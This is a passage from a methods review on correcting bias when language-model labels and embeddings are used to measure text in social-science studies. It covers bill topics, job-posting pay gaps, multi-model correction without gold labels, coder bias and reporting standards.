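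They also tested the correction on 10,000 bills from the US Congress whose policy topics trained coders had labelled. In each of 1,000 simulated studies, they drew 5,000 bills, kept the human labels for only 250, and estimated how a bill's topic was related to facts such as its sponsor's party. Most uncorrected coefficients were badly biased. The corrected ones were close to unbiased, their 95% intervals contained the right answer about 95% of the time, and they were more accurate than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Samples of 125 labels gave similar results. These simulations cover whole samples of bills, but comparing small groups would need more labels.

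The framework treats prediction separately. A study that uses embeddings to predict an outcome, such as whether a bill passes, may look more accurate than it is if the model saw the same texts in training. When Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 bill descriptions, it completed 344 of them word for word. Telling the model to ignore later information barely reduced the number of exact completions. They recommend testing predictions on texts that the model cannot have seen, such as confidential records or documents written after the model's release.

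### Keeping the probabilities

Researchers who use a model to sort texts into categories usually keep only its top choice. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tested whether it is better to keep the probability of every category. They asked three recent models for these probabilities on news sentences, online comments and reports of protests. The probabilities came from the models' written answers, not from logits.

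The probabilities contain information that is lost when only the top choice is kept. Among news sentences that a model labelled as factual, those with a higher stated probability generally had more human votes for "factual". The same was true of sentences labelled as the writer's opinion, but not of those labelled as mixed.

Using a model's probabilities instead of its top choice reduced the error of the regression coefficients in only five of nine combinations of model and dataset without human correction, but in all nine with it. The reduction was between 3% and 21% when Wang and Li corrected the model's output directly, and between 0.6% and 4% when they first trained a predictor on the human labels. For news sentences and protest reports, the smaller reductions saved about 6% to 12% of the labelling at modest budgets. For online comments, the saving ranged from nothing to about 6%.

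Training a predictor mattered more for accuracy than keeping the probabilities. For online comments, correcting the top choices directly was less accurate than using 300 human labels alone, with all three models. Correction with a trained predictor was more accurate than the human labels alone in every case. Still, storing the probabilities takes almost no resources, and a researcher who discards them may be unable to recover them after the model changes.

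### When a classifier assigns the group

In the loneliness example, the researcher knew which group each post came from. Many studies have to infer the group with a classifier, for instance by guessing ethnicity from names or dialect from the text. The inferred group is then a predictor in the regression, and classification errors can distort the estimated gap between groups.

In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) studied this problem with job advertisements. A small language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn postings as remote or not. Farahat then compared pay for remote and other jobs within ten groups of postings with similar industry, experience level and type of work. Using the model's labels, he estimated that remote jobs paid about 9% more (0.086 on the log scale). Correcting the estimate with 650 carefully checked postings raised it to about 15% (0.14).

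The corrected interval runs from roughly 0.08 to 0.19, so it does not by itself rule out the uncorrected figure. Better evidence comes from the employers, who had marked which jobs were remote. Their records gave a gap of 0.150 and let Farahat test which of the model's errors were responsible:

| Labels used in the regression | Estimated pay gap |
|---|---|
| Employers' records | 0.150 |
| Language model | 0.086 |
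| Language model without its false alarms | 0.077 |
| Language model without its misses | 0.153 |
| Language model with the same number of misses, chosen at random | 0.128 |

The model missed 55% of the remote jobs. Those misses caused the bias, and which jobs it missed mattered more than how many. It tended to catch short advertisements that announced remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once, which were for better-paid jobs. Checking a sample of the postings that the model labelled as remote would not have revealed those misses, since about 95% of those labels were right according to the text.

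A dialect classifier could fail in the same way. It would probably miss AAE speakers who write in a style close to SAE, and these speakers may differ in schooling or income from those it identifies. The comparison would then count part of the AAE group as SAE.

To find the misses, people have to read texts that the classifier did not flag. A simple random sample is inefficient for this, because 250 random postings would contain only about 18 missed remote jobs. Farahat instead sampled flagged and unflagged postings separately within each cell, starting with a pilot, and divided the remaining readings according to

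number of readings in a stratum ∝ number of postings in it × spread of the errors found there

The unflagged postings get most of the readings, because one reading there may have to stand for 300 postings.

Farahat also points out that a correct coefficient may not answer the researcher's question. When an effect differs between units, a regression reports a weighted average:

coefficient = w₁ × effect for the treated + w₀ × effect for the untreated

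Smaller groups get larger weights. Remote jobs were 13% of the postings but had 81% of the weight, and the model missed some of them, which made the group look smaller and raised its weight to 92%. After correction, the gap was 0.12 to 0.13 for jobs that were already remote and 0.20 to 0.21 for the others. The larger figure is the relevant one for estimating what would happen if remote work spread, if the gaps reflect a causal effect at all. Researchers can report both gaps if they correct the averages in each cell and not just the final coefficient.

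### Correction without gold-standard labels

Reliable human labels can be expensive or impossible to get. Egami and Shin propose using at least three imperfect labels for each text, for example from three different models. Their method uses the pattern of agreement among the labels to estimate how often each model is right. Three yes–no labels can combine in eight ways, which gives seven independent frequencies, the same as the number of unknowns: the true rate, and each model's sensitivity and false alarm rate.

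Knowing a model's error rates is enough to undo its errors on average. For a label X, the method computes

M = (X − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

In the loneliness example, this turns group B's 37.5% into (0.375 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.30, and group A's 30.5% into (0.305 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.30. The error rates are only estimates, so the method combines the three models in a way that cancels small mistakes:

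H = M₁M₂ + M₁M₃ + M₂M₃ − 2M₁M₂M₃

If mistakes in the rates make every M average 1.05 for texts whose true value is 1, H averages 0.992.

The method depends on the models making their errors independently among texts with the same true label and the same observed characteristics, which can include length, dialect or a whole embedding. When Egami and Shin simulated data that met this condition, the method's 95% intervals contained the right answer 94.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% for a majority vote among the same three labels.

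The new method did less well on real data. Egami and Shin used 1,412 online complaints from China to study whether accusing local officials of wrongdoing affects whether a complaint is passed up to higher authorities. With expert labels for every complaint, the coefficient was −1.04. The three models, used one at a time, gave coefficients from −1.87 to −0.39. The new method gave −0.84, and design-based supervised learning with 500 expert labels gave −1.28. Across repeated samples, the intervals contained the expert-label coefficient 86% of the time for the new method, 98% for design-based supervised learning, and 15% to 57% for the single models.

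Ludwig and colleagues doubt that independence is realistic, because language models share much of their training data and their errors are correlated. Social bias makes this worse, because if all three models mistake the same AAE expressions for hostility, the method will treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy and count those texts as hostile. Adding dialect to the observed characteristics does not solve the problem, since the models would still be wrong about the same AAE texts.

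Egami and Shin suggest choosing models from different families and treating related models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5, as one source. Ordinary human coders can serve as another source even if they are not very accurate, because they are likely to make different mistakes. With four or more labels, researchers can check whether different sets of three lead to the same estimate, but models that share a bias may pass this check. If researchers can afford even a small random sample of reliable labels, they can use it to correct the method's remaining error, and the sources no longer need to be independent.

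### What human labels cannot repair

Methods that use gold-standard labels all move the estimate towards what the coders would have found, so they preserve any bias the coders share with the model. Suppose the coders in the loneliness study wrongly label 10% of group B's non-lonely posts as lonely. They would find a rate of 37% in group B and 30% in group A. The "corrected" gap would again be 7 points, and researchers could not detect the mistake from the statistics.

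What coders know about a text can also sway their labels. Farahat compared readings of 200 job postings with the salary visible and hidden. When the salary was visible, the relationship between pay and the reader's judgements of which jobs were remote was about three times as steep, although the sample was too small to be sure of the size of the effect. Coders have to read the text, so researchers can't hide its dialect from them as they can a salary. The best available check is to compare labels from coders who speak the dialect with those from other coders.

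A vague definition can also go unnoticed when a language model does the labeling. Halterman and Keith compared four widely used codebooks for protests and found that they differ on violence by protesters, strikes, online protests and the minimum number of people. Human coders tend to ask about such cases, which forces the researcher to decide, but a language model will label every text without asking.

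Halterman and Keith simulated a study in which peaceful protests slightly raised an outcome and violent ones strongly lowered it. The theory concerned peaceful protests, but one version of the codebook did not mention violence. With that codebook, design-based supervised learning gave biased estimates even with 1,000 human labels, regardless of the model's accuracy. Halterman and Keith built this result into the simulation, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. The same problem affects comparisons between groups. If a codebook for hostility doesn't say whether friendly insults count, and one group of friends uses them more, the measured gap depends on a choice the codebook left open.

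Small groups need to be oversampled. If a group wrote 5% of the texts, a simple random sample of 400 contains about 20 from that group. With errors like those in group B, the margin on its corrected rate would be about 16 points. Labelling 200 of the group's texts would reduce the margin to 5 points. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, also advise researchers to stratify the hand-labelled texts if they plan to analyse subgroups. Estimates for the whole sample then have to weight each labelled text by 1/π, so that the oversampled group doesn't count too much.

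Finally, these methods suit single values that people can also measure, such as a category, a rating or a coherence score. Nobody can supply the correct values for the 768 entries of an embedding, so these methods can't correct a study that uses whole embeddings as control variables, say to compare the salaries of people with similar résumés. The researcher could replace the embedding with a few characteristics that people can code, such as years of experience, and correct those. Embeddings are safer as inputs to the predictor in design-based supervised learning, where a biased embedding makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

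### What to report

Readers need enough detail to repeat the measurement and to judge the correction. A study that compares groups should publish the definition and recipe that its authors wrote down before any test (model version, prompt, layer, pooling rule and similarity measure), adding the date of use and, for surprisal, the way of combining tokens. It should also report:

- who labelled the texts, what information they could see, and how well they agreed within each group;
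- the number of labelled texts in each group and their probabilities of selection;
- the average error and its spread in each group, and for a classifier also the sensitivity and specificity;
- the main estimate without correction, with correction and from the human labels alone, each with a confidence interval.

The version matters because companies can withdraw a commercial model or change it without announcing it, as Fang and colleagues warn. Saving the embeddings and probabilities protects against both. Some texts will be too unclear for anyone to label. Farahat found many job postings that did not say where the work takes place, and reported the results under two different assumptions about them.

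The loneliness study could then report a gap between the groups of 7.0 points (95% interval 6.6 to 7.4) from the classifier alone, and of 0 points (−4.3 to 4.3) after correction with 400 human labels per group. Readers would know that the classifier's errors produced the original gap, and that the study is too small to rule out a real difference of 4 points.
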